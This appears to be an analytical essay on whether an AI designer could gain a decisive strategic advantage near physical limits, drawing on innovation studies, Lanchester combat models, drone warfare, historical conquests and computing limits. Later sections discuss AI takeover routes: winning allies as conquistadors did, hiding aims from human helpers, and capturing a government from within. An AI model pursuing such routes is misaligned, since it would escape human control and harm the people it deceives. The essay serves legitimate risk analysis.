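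Henderson and Clark (1990) named this kind of change in *Architectural Innovation*. An architectural innovation changes how a product's components work together but leaves the core idea behind each component alone. In their example, for a company that makes large ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning is a radical one, since it needs compressors and refrigerants. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because it has much the same blade, motor and controls as the ceiling fan, but they interact differently. The motor sits in the room with the blade, and the housing has to be small and light.

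"Architectural Innovation" (Henderson and Clark, 1990) tests whether new arrangements of largely familiar components can unseat an industry's leading firms. Henderson and Clark studied the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. They collected data on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Four times, such a new arrangement spread through the industry, and each time the leading firm lost its place to a newcomer.

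The first change was a small one. Early machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which could cause damage and contamination, so the new ones held it slightly above. The mechanism that set the gap had only needed to keep the mask and wafer apart while the operator aligned them. Now it also had to keep the gap precise and even during the exposure, which depended on how it worked with the rest of the machine. Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half of the market for the old machines, was the first to offer the new feature, in 1973, but it modified its gap mechanism only slightly. When customers complained of inaccuracy, Kasper blamed their processing, which had usually been the cause of such problems with the old machines. When Canon brought out a much better design, a team at Kasper examined it and concluded that it was a copy of Kasper's. Kasper left the industry in 1981. Canon accounted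 for 67% of all sales of the new machines through 1986, and Kasper for 8%.

Henderson and Clark argue that firms miss new arrangements of components because of how they store what they know. Once an industry settles on one design, each firm sets up a group for each component, and the groups learn which questions to ask one another. A new arrangement makes some of those questions the wrong ones, but nobody has the job of noticing. Engineers at GCA, a later market leader, were very good at improving components but had great difficulty working out why a rival machine from Nikon was better. An AI system that could consider the whole design at once might avoid this mistake, but it might also repeat it if it had learned from thousands of existing designs which interactions were safe to ignore.

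The finest pattern the machines could print shrank from at least 15 microns to less than half a micron, a thirtyfold improvement, while the core ideas stayed the same. Rearrangement accounts for only part of this, because lenses, light sources and alignment systems all improved a great deal over the same period, and even Canon's first design needed a more accurate gap mechanism. Henderson and Clark also chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of rearrangement, so it can't show how often rearrangement succeeds.

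### How newcomers won in disk drives

Christensen found a similar pattern in disk drives. In his study of components, newcomers were at a disadvantage against established firms, but in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II*, also from 1992, he found that newcomers had the advantage in architecture. The new architectures were mostly smaller drives, which at first performed worse by the standards of existing customers. In 1981 a typical drive with 8-inch disks stored 60 megabytes, at about $50 a megabyte. One with 5.25-inch disks stored only 10, at about $200 a megabyte, and took five times as long to find data. But it took up a quarter of the space, weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000. Minicomputer makers had little use for it, but desktop computer makers needed a small, light, cheap drive.

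An engineer who plotted capacity against effort would have placed the small drive far below the large one and seen no threat. Christensen therefore thought the usual picture, in which a new S-curve starts below the old one and crosses it on the same measure, was misleading for architectural change. The newcomers first competed on a measure that established firms ignored, then improved their drives until they were good enough for those firms' customers as well.

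Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1996), in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, followed the industry's firms from 1975 to 1990, when most of them failed. Firms that adopted the main elements of what became the standard design were more than twice as likely to survive as firms that ignored them. Two of those elements were architectural and two were components, and the architectural ones had the stronger effect. The use of new components made no significant difference to survival. They also cite Christensen's earlier estimates of how often newcomers succeeded:

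| Newcomer's strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Proven technology in a new market | 65% |
| New technology in a new market | 38% |
| Any technology in an established market | 11% |

Four firms each contributed one element of the standard disk-drive design. IBM sealed the disks and heads in a dust-free case, and Shugart, Seagate and Quantum supplied the other three elements. In 1983 Maxtor, which had only just entered the industry, announced the first drive to combine all four. Anyone who followed the industry closely could have seen most of the elements beforehand, so a designer who was good at combining other people's ideas might have arrived at the design sooner.

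However, commercial survival is an indirect measure of technical progress, and a firm's choice of market probably mattered as much as its design. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, also points out that Christensen's wider theory of how newcomers overthrow established firms came mainly from this one industry, that researchers have seldom tested it, and that the few published quantitative tests failed to confirm it. The safer conclusion is that disk drives, like Foster's detergents, had headroom on a measure that the leading firms weren't tracking. A designer who wants power benefits from such headroom only if the neglected measure matters in a contest.

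### Searching through combinations

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five parts from a list of 100. Building and testing one combination a week would take 1.4 million years, while a simulator that tested a thousand a second would finish in 21 hours. A list of 200 parts would give about 34 times as many combinations. Most combinations are useless, however. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream when his colleague Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar.

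The gain from a larger search depends on how the quality of the combinations varies. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones treats each combination as a recipe whose quality is a random draw. Researchers test recipes and use only the best one found so far. After K tests, the chance that the next recipe beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality, because each recipe, including the next one, is equally likely to be the best.

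Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that the chance of a recipe being better than x is exp(−x). The record among K recipes is then roughly the x at which exp(−x) equals 1/K, which is ln K. The average record is slightly higher, at about ln K + 0.577. That is 7.5 for a thousand recipes, 14.4 for a million and 18.7 for all 75 million combinations in the example. Every tenfold increase in the number of recipes adds about 2.3 to the record.

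Other distributions give very different results:

| How quality varies | Average best of 1,000 | Average best of 1,000,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and a limit of 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.1% |
| Normal (standard deviations above the average) | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.6 standard deviations |
| Exponential, average of 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.9 times |
| Pareto with exponent 3 (a few recipes are far better than the rest) | 13.5 | 135 | 10 times |

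The top row is the sceptic's case. If physics limits quality and good combinations are common, a thousand tests get almost all the way to the limit, and a million can add only a tenth of a per cent. If combinations near the limit are rare, however, a superhuman designer could keep improving for a long time before the limit made any difference. The number of good combinations therefore matters as well as the limit itself.

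A searcher's relative lead also tends to shrink. With the exponential distribution, a designer who has tested a thousand times as many recipes as its rival always leads by about 6.9. Its best recipe is 1.9 times as good as the rival's when the rival has tested a thousand, but only about 1.5 times as good when the rival has tested a million. As on the S-curve, the same multiple of effort gives a smaller relative advantage in a field that people have already searched thoroughly. With the Pareto distribution, the designer's best recipe remains ten times as good as the rival's.

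Charles Jones uses patents to judge which distribution fits. If a few ideas were vastly better than the rest, as in a Pareto distribution, a steady flow of record-breaking ideas could sustain steady economic growth. If the best ideas are only slightly better than the next best, growth needs more and more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fitted the first possibility. But in 2019 they received 186,000 of the 390,000 patents granted in the United States, and the number of breakthrough patents grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones concludes that the evidence favours the second possibility, though he grants that the legal meaning of a patent may have changed. Evidence about whole economies also doesn't show how the possible designs for one kind of pump or radar vary.

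Jones's explanation of growth depends on new ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, so one new ingredient doubles their number. Since ln 2^N is N × ln 2, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients whose recipes people have tested. Nobody could test every recipe even for 100 ingredients, since there are more than 10^30. Jones replies that people discard bad ideas quickly, as chess grandmasters often find the best move without considering most of the alternatives. Good judgement therefore has the same effect as a larger search. If a designer could reject 99 of every 100 recipes without testing them, and never rejected a good one, each test would be worth a hundred, which in the exponential case raises the record by ln 100, or about 4.6.

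Jones assumes in his model that the quality of each recipe is independent of the others, but recipes with most of their ingredients in common usually perform similarly. This similarity means there are fewer distinct ideas to find than there are combinations, but it also lets a designer move from a good design to a better one nearby. Urania, the program that designed gravitational wave detectors, depended on this similarity and on a reliable simulator. Without such a simulator, the designer has to build and test its recipes, and then the number of tests it can run matters far more than the number of combinations.

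### Cheap military drones

The drones now used to fight in Ukraine combine mature parts. A typical first-person-view (FPV) drone has four electric motors, a lithium battery, a small camera, a radio and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the camera's view through goggles and steers the drone into its target. Hobbyists were racing unarmed versions years before the full-scale invasion of 2022. A conventional guided missile usually carries its own costly sensors and guidance system. A person on the ground guides an FPV drone by video, so the part that explodes can be cheap. Like the small disk drives, FPV drones do worse on most traditional measures, including speed, size of charge and usually range, but they are far cheaper.

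*Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, July 2026) reports a case in which the target cost 47,500 times as much as the weapon. Newspapers report hits like this because they are unusual. But even if a thousand drones had missed for each hit, the drones would have cost about $400,000, or 2% of the helicopter's price.

Drones also have a very large overall effect. Ukraine's General Staff attributes about 70% of Russia's serious casualties in September (32,739 of 46,230) to them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Drones make movement deadly over an area reaching 20 kilometres, and a Ukrainian military spokesman says Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. The casualty figures are Ukraine's count of its enemy's losses, and Ukrainian units have a reason to film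 and claim as many hits as they can because verified hits earn points that they exchange for more drones and equipment. Even if the true share were a third lower, drones would still account for nearly half of the casualties.

This did not require any motor or battery to come close to doubling in performance. Someone who assessed each component separately and judged it mature would have missed one of the most important changes in land warfare in decades. This is the best evidence that combinations matter, though mass production also contributed to the change. Ukraine plans to make at least three million FPV drones in 2026 and Russia 3.5 million, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

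The enemy soon attacked the weakest part, the radio link. A jammer that drowns out the signal makes the drone useless however good its motors are. Drone makers responded by replacing the radio with an optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries the commands and video. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. This too was a new use of old ideas. Armies have steered missiles through trailing wires since the 1950s, and telephone companies have used optical fibre since the 1970s.

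The fibre then became the bottleneck. Its price rose from about $4 a kilometre to nearly $30, which raised the cost of fibre for a 30-kilometre flight from about $120 to about $900, more than twice the price of the drone that hit the helicopter. Analysts at the Chinese bank Huatai Securities expect drone makers to need up to 146 million kilometres of fibre in 2026, 155% more than the year before. Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive* (2026) adds that builders of AI data centres are competing for the same fibre, and that a shortage of the glass blanks that manufacturers draw into fibre is limiting supply. Some Ukrainian firms are returning to wireless control or using Starlink satellite terminals at about $300 each.

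Russia has the advantage in buying optical fibre because it buys centrally and in bulk from China, which makes more than half of the world's supply, while Ukrainian firms buy through hundreds of companies and middlemen. A better designer could reduce the need for fibre or find another way round jamming, but it would still have to obtain the parts. Both armies also use other cheap combinations of mature parts, including nets hung over roads, cages welded onto vehicles and drones that ram other drones.

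A combination of ordinary parts is also easy to copy. A soldier who picks up a crashed drone with a spool of fibre on it can see at once how it works, whereas Kasper's engineers could examine Canon's machine and miss what made it better. Both sides now make FPV drones by the million, and neither has kept the idea to itself for long. A superhuman designer could perhaps have combined the parts years earlier, since most of them were on sale by the mid-2010s. To keep its lead after the first attack, it would have needed a combination that its enemies couldn't understand from the wreckage, or parts that they couldn't buy.

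## How large and how long a lead must be to decide a contest

The argument from physical limits assumes that a decisive strategic advantage needs large improvements. If small ones can win wars, a superhuman designer could threaten the world by making mature technology a few per cent better than anyone else's. The improvement needed depends on the size of the opponent's forces and on which measure of performance decides the contest. How long the lead must last depends on how quickly the designer can build and use what it has designed.

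### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how two forces would wear each other down under constant fire. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. R and G are the numbers of units still fighting on the red and green sides. Each red unit destroys r green units a day, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so

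dR/dt = −g × G

dG/dt = −r × R

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that r × R² − g × G² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, red can't run out of units. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and can also lose more units before it is wiped out.

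Suppose each side has 1,000 units and red's are 20% more effective, so that r is 1.2 times g. If g is 1, the constant is 1.2 × 1,000² − 1,000², or 200,000. When the last green unit falls, 1.2 × R² must equal 200,000, so red has 408 units left. The 20% edge is enough to destroy the whole opposing force, but green could have matched red's strength by starting with only 95 more units, because 1,095² is about 1.2 × 1,000².

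| Edge in effectiveness | Better side's survivors out of 1,000 | Opponents needed for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 125 | 1,008 |
| 11% | 315 | 1,054 |
| 20% | 408 | 1,095 |
| 2 times | 707 | 1,414 |
| 10 times | 949 | 3,162 |
| 100 times | 995 | 10,000 |

In the earlier example of a shrinking lead, the leader had an edge of 1.6% over a follower at 98% of the limit and 11% over a follower at 88%. Either edge would decide an otherwise even fight, but an opponent could cancel either with a few dozen more units.

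Dominating the world takes a much larger lead than winning one fight between equal forces. A country with a tenth of the world's military units, facing the other nine tenths together, would need units 81 times as effective as theirs just to draw. No improvement to a mature technology comes near that. If the country could fight nine opponents of its own size one after another, it would need units only nine times as effective.

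Strategy can therefore make up for a good deal of missing technology. In MacKay's example, each green unit is three times as effective as a red unit, but there are half as many greens. If 1,000 greens meet 2,000 reds at once, the reds win and have 1,000 units left. If the greens can split the reds into two groups of 1,000 and fight them separately, the greens win with the same weapons and have 577 units left. Splitting an enemy into N equal groups and fighting them one at a time divides its fighting strength by N.

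### How well the law fits real battles

The square law assumes what MacKay calls "constant tactically-blind slaughter", in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit, picks a new target as soon as it destroys the last one, and never becomes more or less effective. Nobody retreats, hides or brings up reinforcements.

Other conditions give other laws. Artillery firing blindly into a wood hits fewer soldiers when there are fewer to hit, and in that case fighting strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square. MacKay also reports an analysis of many battles by the researcher Dean Hartley, whose best fit implies an exponent of about 0.7. The choice of exponent changes the value of the same 20% edge:

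| Exponent on numbers | Better side's survivors out of 1,000 | Opponents needed for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 408 | 1,095 |
| 1 (linear law) | 167 | 1,200 |
| 0.7 (Hartley's fit) | 77 | 1,298 |

With a lower exponent, the better side loses more units when it wins, but its opponent needs more extra units to prevent that win. Anyone who expects greater numbers to cancel out a designer's edge is assuming an exponent well above 1.

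The best support for the square law comes from a single battle, Iwo Jima. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that the law matched the American losses there, and according to Stymfal (2022) analysts have widely used it as the default for large modern battles ever since. Stymfal thinks it may work in some cases, particularly when forces are concentrated. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that when Stymfal fitted several laws to the Iwo Jima data, the square law accounted for 99% of the variation, a logarithmic law for 94% and the linear law for 90%. The battle therefore doesn't clearly rule out the alternatives.

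Elsewhere, Lanchester's square law fits poorly. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted the German offensive of 1944–45. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that many versions of the equations fitted daily losses about equally well, but that none with constant effectiveness fitted very well. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests, none of which established the square law for land combat. In it, the historian Christopher Lawrence adds that Lanchester didn't think the law applied to land combat.

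Seven of those nine tests concern Kursk, the Ardennes or both, so they represent fewer than nine independent failures. MacKay suggests that a poor fit is to be expected, because armies fighting under the conditions the model assumes cannot keep careful records, and good records tend to come from a series of small engagements. Still, if effectiveness changes from day to day with terrain and tactics, a 20% edge in equipment may be smaller than the normal variation in how well each side fights.

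The model can also underestimate a small force with far better equipment. Suppose 100 green units, each 50 times as effective as a red one, face 1,000 reds. By the square law, the reds win with 707 left. But MacKay points out that in the early stages the greens have targets everywhere, while the reds can't use their full numbers. In his equations for that situation, only 82 reds remain when the greens have lost half their force, and the remaining greens would then win even under the square law. This helps only a designer whose units are many times better than its opponents', which again requires a technology with a lot of room for improvement.

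### Counting failures instead of successes

In the earlier example of two missile defences near the limit, one stops 98.2% of incoming missiles and the other 99.75%. Out of 1,000 missiles, the first lets through 18 and the second 2.5.

Suppose two fleets of 1,000 ships have identical missiles and differ only in these defences. Their interception rates are nearly equal, but each shot from the better-defended fleet is 7.2 times as likely to get through. If the fleets fight by the square law, the better-defended one wins with 928 ships left, and its opponent would have needed 2,683 ships to draw.

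The value of the better defence depends on how many hits a country can bear. If a single nuclear warhead is too many, the relevant measure is the chance of stopping all of them. The table assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently.

| Warheads fired | Expected hits at 98.2% | Expected hits at 99.75% | Chance of no hits at 98.2% | Chance of no hits at 99.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
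| 20 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 70% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 16% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 2.5 | almost none | 8% |

The better system could change what a government dares to do when facing 100 warheads. Even the better system would probably let through at least one of 1,000 warheads, and a country with that many could still deter the leader. An attacker can also restore its old number of hits by firing 7.2 times as many missiles, which it may be able to afford if they are as cheap as small drones.

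This way of counting matters only where the shortfall causes the harm. An aircraft that flies at 99.75% of some maximum speed has little advantage over one at 98.2%, because the missing 1.8% makes almost no difference to its pilot. A sceptic can therefore argue from a shrinking lead in speed, range or fuel efficiency, but would first need to check how much harm each failure does before arguing the same way about interception, detection or reliability.

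### What a leader can build before its rival catches up

An advantage near the limit disappears when the rival reaches the same performance. In the earlier example of two developers starting at 90% of the limit, the faster one's advantage was already shrinking after three years. Such a leader has to use its advantage quickly, and it has to build its designs before it can fight with them.

Suppose two air forces each have 1,000 aircraft and replace 200 a year. One gets a design that is 20% more effective, six months before the other gets an equally good one. Each needs two years to set up a factory, so the rival's first new aircraft still appears six months after the leader's. By then the leader has built only 100 of the new aircraft. Its fleet is 2% more effective on average, and by the square law the rival can offset that with ten extra aircraft. With a lead of four years, the leader would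 have 800 new aircraft and a 16% edge, and the rival would need 77 extra aircraft to offset it.

A leader that could replace its entire fleet in six months would get the full 20% from the shorter lead. Faster production therefore makes a short lead more valuable, even if the design is no better. Software is the extreme case, since a developer can copy a better program onto every suitable machine within hours and use it for nearly the whole six-month lead.

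Once the rival has caught up, the leader keeps only what it gained while it was ahead. It might have destroyed the rival's factories, occupied territory, won over the rival's allies or forced it to accept inspections. If it did none of these, the contest is even again.

### The American nuclear monopoly

If any lead in modern history should have been decisive, it was the American lead in atomic weapons. The first atomic bombs were about 2,000 times as effective per unit of weight as earlier explosives. The United States tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union took until August 1949 to do the same, even though it had spies in the Manhattan Project, as Kokotajlo notes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019).

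The American lead in atomic weapons gave the United States much less control than the size of the lead suggests. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and in 1948 blockaded West Berlin, which the Western powers supplied by air rather than threaten nuclear war. In 1946 the United States had also proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection, but the Soviet Union refused.

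The American atomic monopoly did not decide the contest with the Soviet Union, partly because bombs were slow to manufacture. The United States had about nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and few bombers could carry them. At 20 kilotons each, 50 bombs had the explosive power of a million tons of TNT. The Western Allies had dropped about 1.4 million tons of bombs on Germany, which went on fighting until armies occupied it. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

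The fact that the United States didn't conquer the world is weak evidence about whether it could have. A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, and as Kokotajlo says, its holder may or may not use it. The stockpile figures and the Harmon estimate are better evidence, and they suggest that the United States lacked the ability for most of the four years. But it had sent most of its soldiers home and let many of its weapon scientists leave. A government set on conquest would have built bombs faster, and a superhuman designer might have built thousands in the same four years.

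### Leads when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo argues that a much shorter lead could be decisive if progress were faster. He assumes a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He puts the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. Many people expect no single project to win in a soft takeoff, because its rivals would never be far behind.

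He first compares countries using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means about a 90% chance of winning. By his estimate, the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860, when navies had iron-hulled steamships. If a 30-year lead was enough then, he reasons, about three years would be enough in a world moving 10 times as fast, and about four months in one moving 100 times as fast.

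Finally, he argues that an AI project could keep such a lead. Spies and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times as effective just because research had sped up, and investors already support AI companies that go years without a profit. The leading project could use everyone else's published ideas while keeping its own secret. Other countries might form a coalition against it, but he thinks sharing AI research would be harder than organising a trade embargo.

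The ships and aircraft in his examples were improving rapidly or moving to a new design approach. A 30-year lead in a mature technology, such as electric motors, gives a much smaller advantage. His estimate of how long a lead must be therefore applies to technologies that still have room to improve.

Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is a year ahead. If the rival's progress then becomes ten times as fast, because published research has sped up for everyone, the same 100 ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas, which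 would take nine years if it added 100 a year and the rival rediscovered none of them.

Faster research doesn't reduce the number of ideas a leader needs to decide a contest. Suppose a decisive lead is 30 years of progress at the old pace, or 3,000 ideas. At ten times that pace, 3,000 ideas take only three years, but a leader with 100 secret ideas still has a thirtieth of what it needs. Acceleration helps the leader only if its secret discoveries speed up by more than the research it shares with its rivals.

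Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a strong automatic force works against a decisive advantage to the extent that progress is spread among many projects. He still thinks that leads of four months to three years are common and would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff. He adds that one project might still succeed by doing a large share of the important research itself, and guesses that 30% at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. A company might also take over a government from within, through lobbying, activism and some trickery, instead of fighting it.

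### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Kokotajlo also argues that conquerors have often succeeded without an overwhelming technical lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make a similar point in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that groups of people, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have repeatedly turned fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance over others. They expect the advantages of AI systems to be large.

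AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay by Kokotajlo, describes three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and within about two years conquered the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

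Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. He doesn't believe that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the Europeans' main advantage besides weapons was experience. They had conquered foreign societies before and had learned whom to ally with, when to break their word and how to take a ruler hostage, while their opponents had never faced such an invasion.

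The main rival explanation is disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro and killed their emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war. An epidemic also struck the Aztec capital before Cortés's final siege. In Africa, disease killed Europeans instead, and they conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria and much better weapons.

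After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He later read three books by historians and dropped the limitation. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who had no help from an epidemic and faced some enemies with more cannon than he had. However, Albuquerque only took ports, which he could attack and supply by sea. In the Americas, the Spaniards would still have been heavily outnumbered if disease had killed nine people in ten. But a society that has lost most of its people and leaders may be too disorganised to use those who remain, so the numbers alone don't show how much disease contributed to the Spanish victories.

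The difference allies made is easier to calculate. AI Impacts puts Cortés's force in the final siege at about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. By the square law, 1,000 Spaniards fighting 80,000 defenders alone would have had to be 6,400 times as effective, an advantage that swords and cannon could not provide. If 80,000 allies who fight as well as the defenders join them, and each Spaniard is as effective as 20 allies, MacKay's version of the law for mixed forces gives a different result. The attackers' strength is their total effectiveness times their total number, or 100,000 × 81,000. That is 27% more than the defenders' 80,000², and the attackers win with 46% of their force left.

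The 20 is only a guess, and the model does not describe sieges. But the calculation shows how a thousand well-armed men could decide a war between two much larger, evenly matched forces. It also makes the conquest look less like a victory of 500 men over millions. Many peoples in the region were hostile to one another and wanted allies against the strongest power, and some could reasonably have thought they were using the Spaniards.

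Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, accepts much of this and describes a military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next fight, so a conqueror can start small and never has to be stronger than all its opponents combined. When asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that about six to twelve expeditions had found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly ended the same way.

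For the argument from limits, the conquests are weak evidence that a few per cent of extra performance is enough to decide a contest. Steel swords, horses and ocean-going ships were new approaches in the Americas, rather than improvements on anything the Aztecs used. The conquests are better evidence that a modest overall advantage can grow once it attracts allies. An AI system could gain allies in the same way without new physical technology, for example by advising one side in a human conflict.

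### Skill, technology and other resources

The Gulf War of 1991 shows how technology and skill can multiply each other's effects. A coalition of about 795,000 troops destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost some 240 people in combat, fewer than one in 3,000. Many observers credited advanced weapons such as precision bombs and thermal tank sights, but the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that these weapons could be so effective only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. Iraqi crews, for instance, piled loose sand around their tanks, which marked their positions without stopping shells, and many units posted no sentries far enough forward to warn of an attack.

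Biddle pointed to American and British units that had attacked in older or lightly armoured vehicles and also lost very few people. In his computer simulations of one tank battle, the attackers' losses rose sharply when either the Iraqis avoided their mistakes or the Americans lost their technical advantages. Critics put more weight on the 38 days of bombing before the ground attack, though Biddle replied that plenty of Iraqi units had survived it and fought back. One war with an unusually large gap in skill can't show how much each factor usually contributes. If Biddle is right, the same equipment can help much more against a careless opponent than against a careful one. A superhuman planner might then gain more from its opponents' mistakes than from better weapons, and careful human defenders could prevent much of that gain.

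Grace doubts that intelligence is as powerful as these arguments suggest. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence will eventually outweigh differences in these. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but don't rule over them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is a modest reward for a large difference in test scores. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than average.

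Grace's examples are good evidence that ordinary differences in intelligence seldom decide who holds power. They are weaker evidence about a system that could outthink every expert in every relevant field, or about large numbers of such systems working together, because people may be too alike for comparisons between them to reveal much about a superhuman designer. Grace anticipates this objection and points to chess, where the gap between the best and worst human players is large compared with the gap between amateurs and players who move at random. But chess is a single skill, and someone who plays far better than everyone else may be no better at winning allies or running a war.

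Her list of other resources matters more for takeover than her examples do. People control the money, factories and armies that an AI system would need, and they may refuse to pay it, employ it or let it own anything. She expects AI systems to be especially disadvantaged in trust, because people can't easily tell what goals such a system has. Cortés could offer the Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, help against an enemy they had fought for decades. An AI system that needed human allies would have to offer them something as valuable and convince them it would keep its word, or hide what they were helping it to do.

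## How much room is left in the capabilities that takeover claims rely on

People who expect an AI takeover usually point to more powerful computing, molecular nanotechnology, automated factories, hacking, persuasion, planning, engineered diseases or the number of AI systems that could work at once, and rarely to better motors or pumps. People can calculate physical limits for only some of these. Computing is far from its limit, while metal smelting is close to its own. Nobody has worked out a limit for hacking or persuasion, so the main evidence about room for improvement in those areas is whether AI systems already outperform the best people.

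### Computing

The broadest estimates come from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note. It measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing that would give the same result with today's methods. An algorithm that needs half as much computing doubles effective compute, as does building twice as many chips.

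| Improvement | Room, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips of the present kind | about 2 | Epoch AI's model of today's chip technology |
| More efficient chips of any kind that erases information | about 6.5, including the 2 above | Landauer's limit |
| Better software | about 12 | A comparison with human learning |
| More chips, powered from Earth | about 5 | AI's share of electricity, and the sunlight that reaches Earth |
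| More chips, powered from space | a further 9 | The Sun's total output |

The first row concerns CMOS, the technology in almost all of today's processors. Forethought uses a figure of 200 times for the remaining gain in energy efficiency, while *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a range of 50 to 1,000. Computers have become about a quadrillion times more efficient since 1946, doubling in efficiency roughly every year and a half. At that pace, another 200-fold gain would take about 12 years.

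Much of the energy used in computing goes to moving data rather than calculating. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit calculation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), sending one bit across a chip uses 600, and fetching one bit from main memory uses about 5,000. Chips reduce the energy spent moving data per calculation by using each number many times. But even if a designer cut the energy used by calculations to zero, moving the data would still take energy.

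Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, applies to any computer that erases information. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory cell that could have held a 0 or a 1 into one known state. This halves the number of states the chip could be in. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by absorbing heat. The minimum is

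E = kB × T × ln 2

where kB is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought assumes that a calculation takes in two 8-bit numbers and gives out one, which loses eight bits, and adds a little for intermediate steps. Ten erasures per calculation give a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Chips now manage about 10^13, so they could improve about three million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

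The assumption of ten erasures is the weakest step in this estimate. A real multiplying circuit contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard information with each operation. If a calculation erased 1,000 bits, only 4.5 orders of magnitude would remain. According to *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (Potapov 2026), Landauer's bound also assumes infinitely slow operation, so a chip that works at a useful speed has to waste more energy. However, a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

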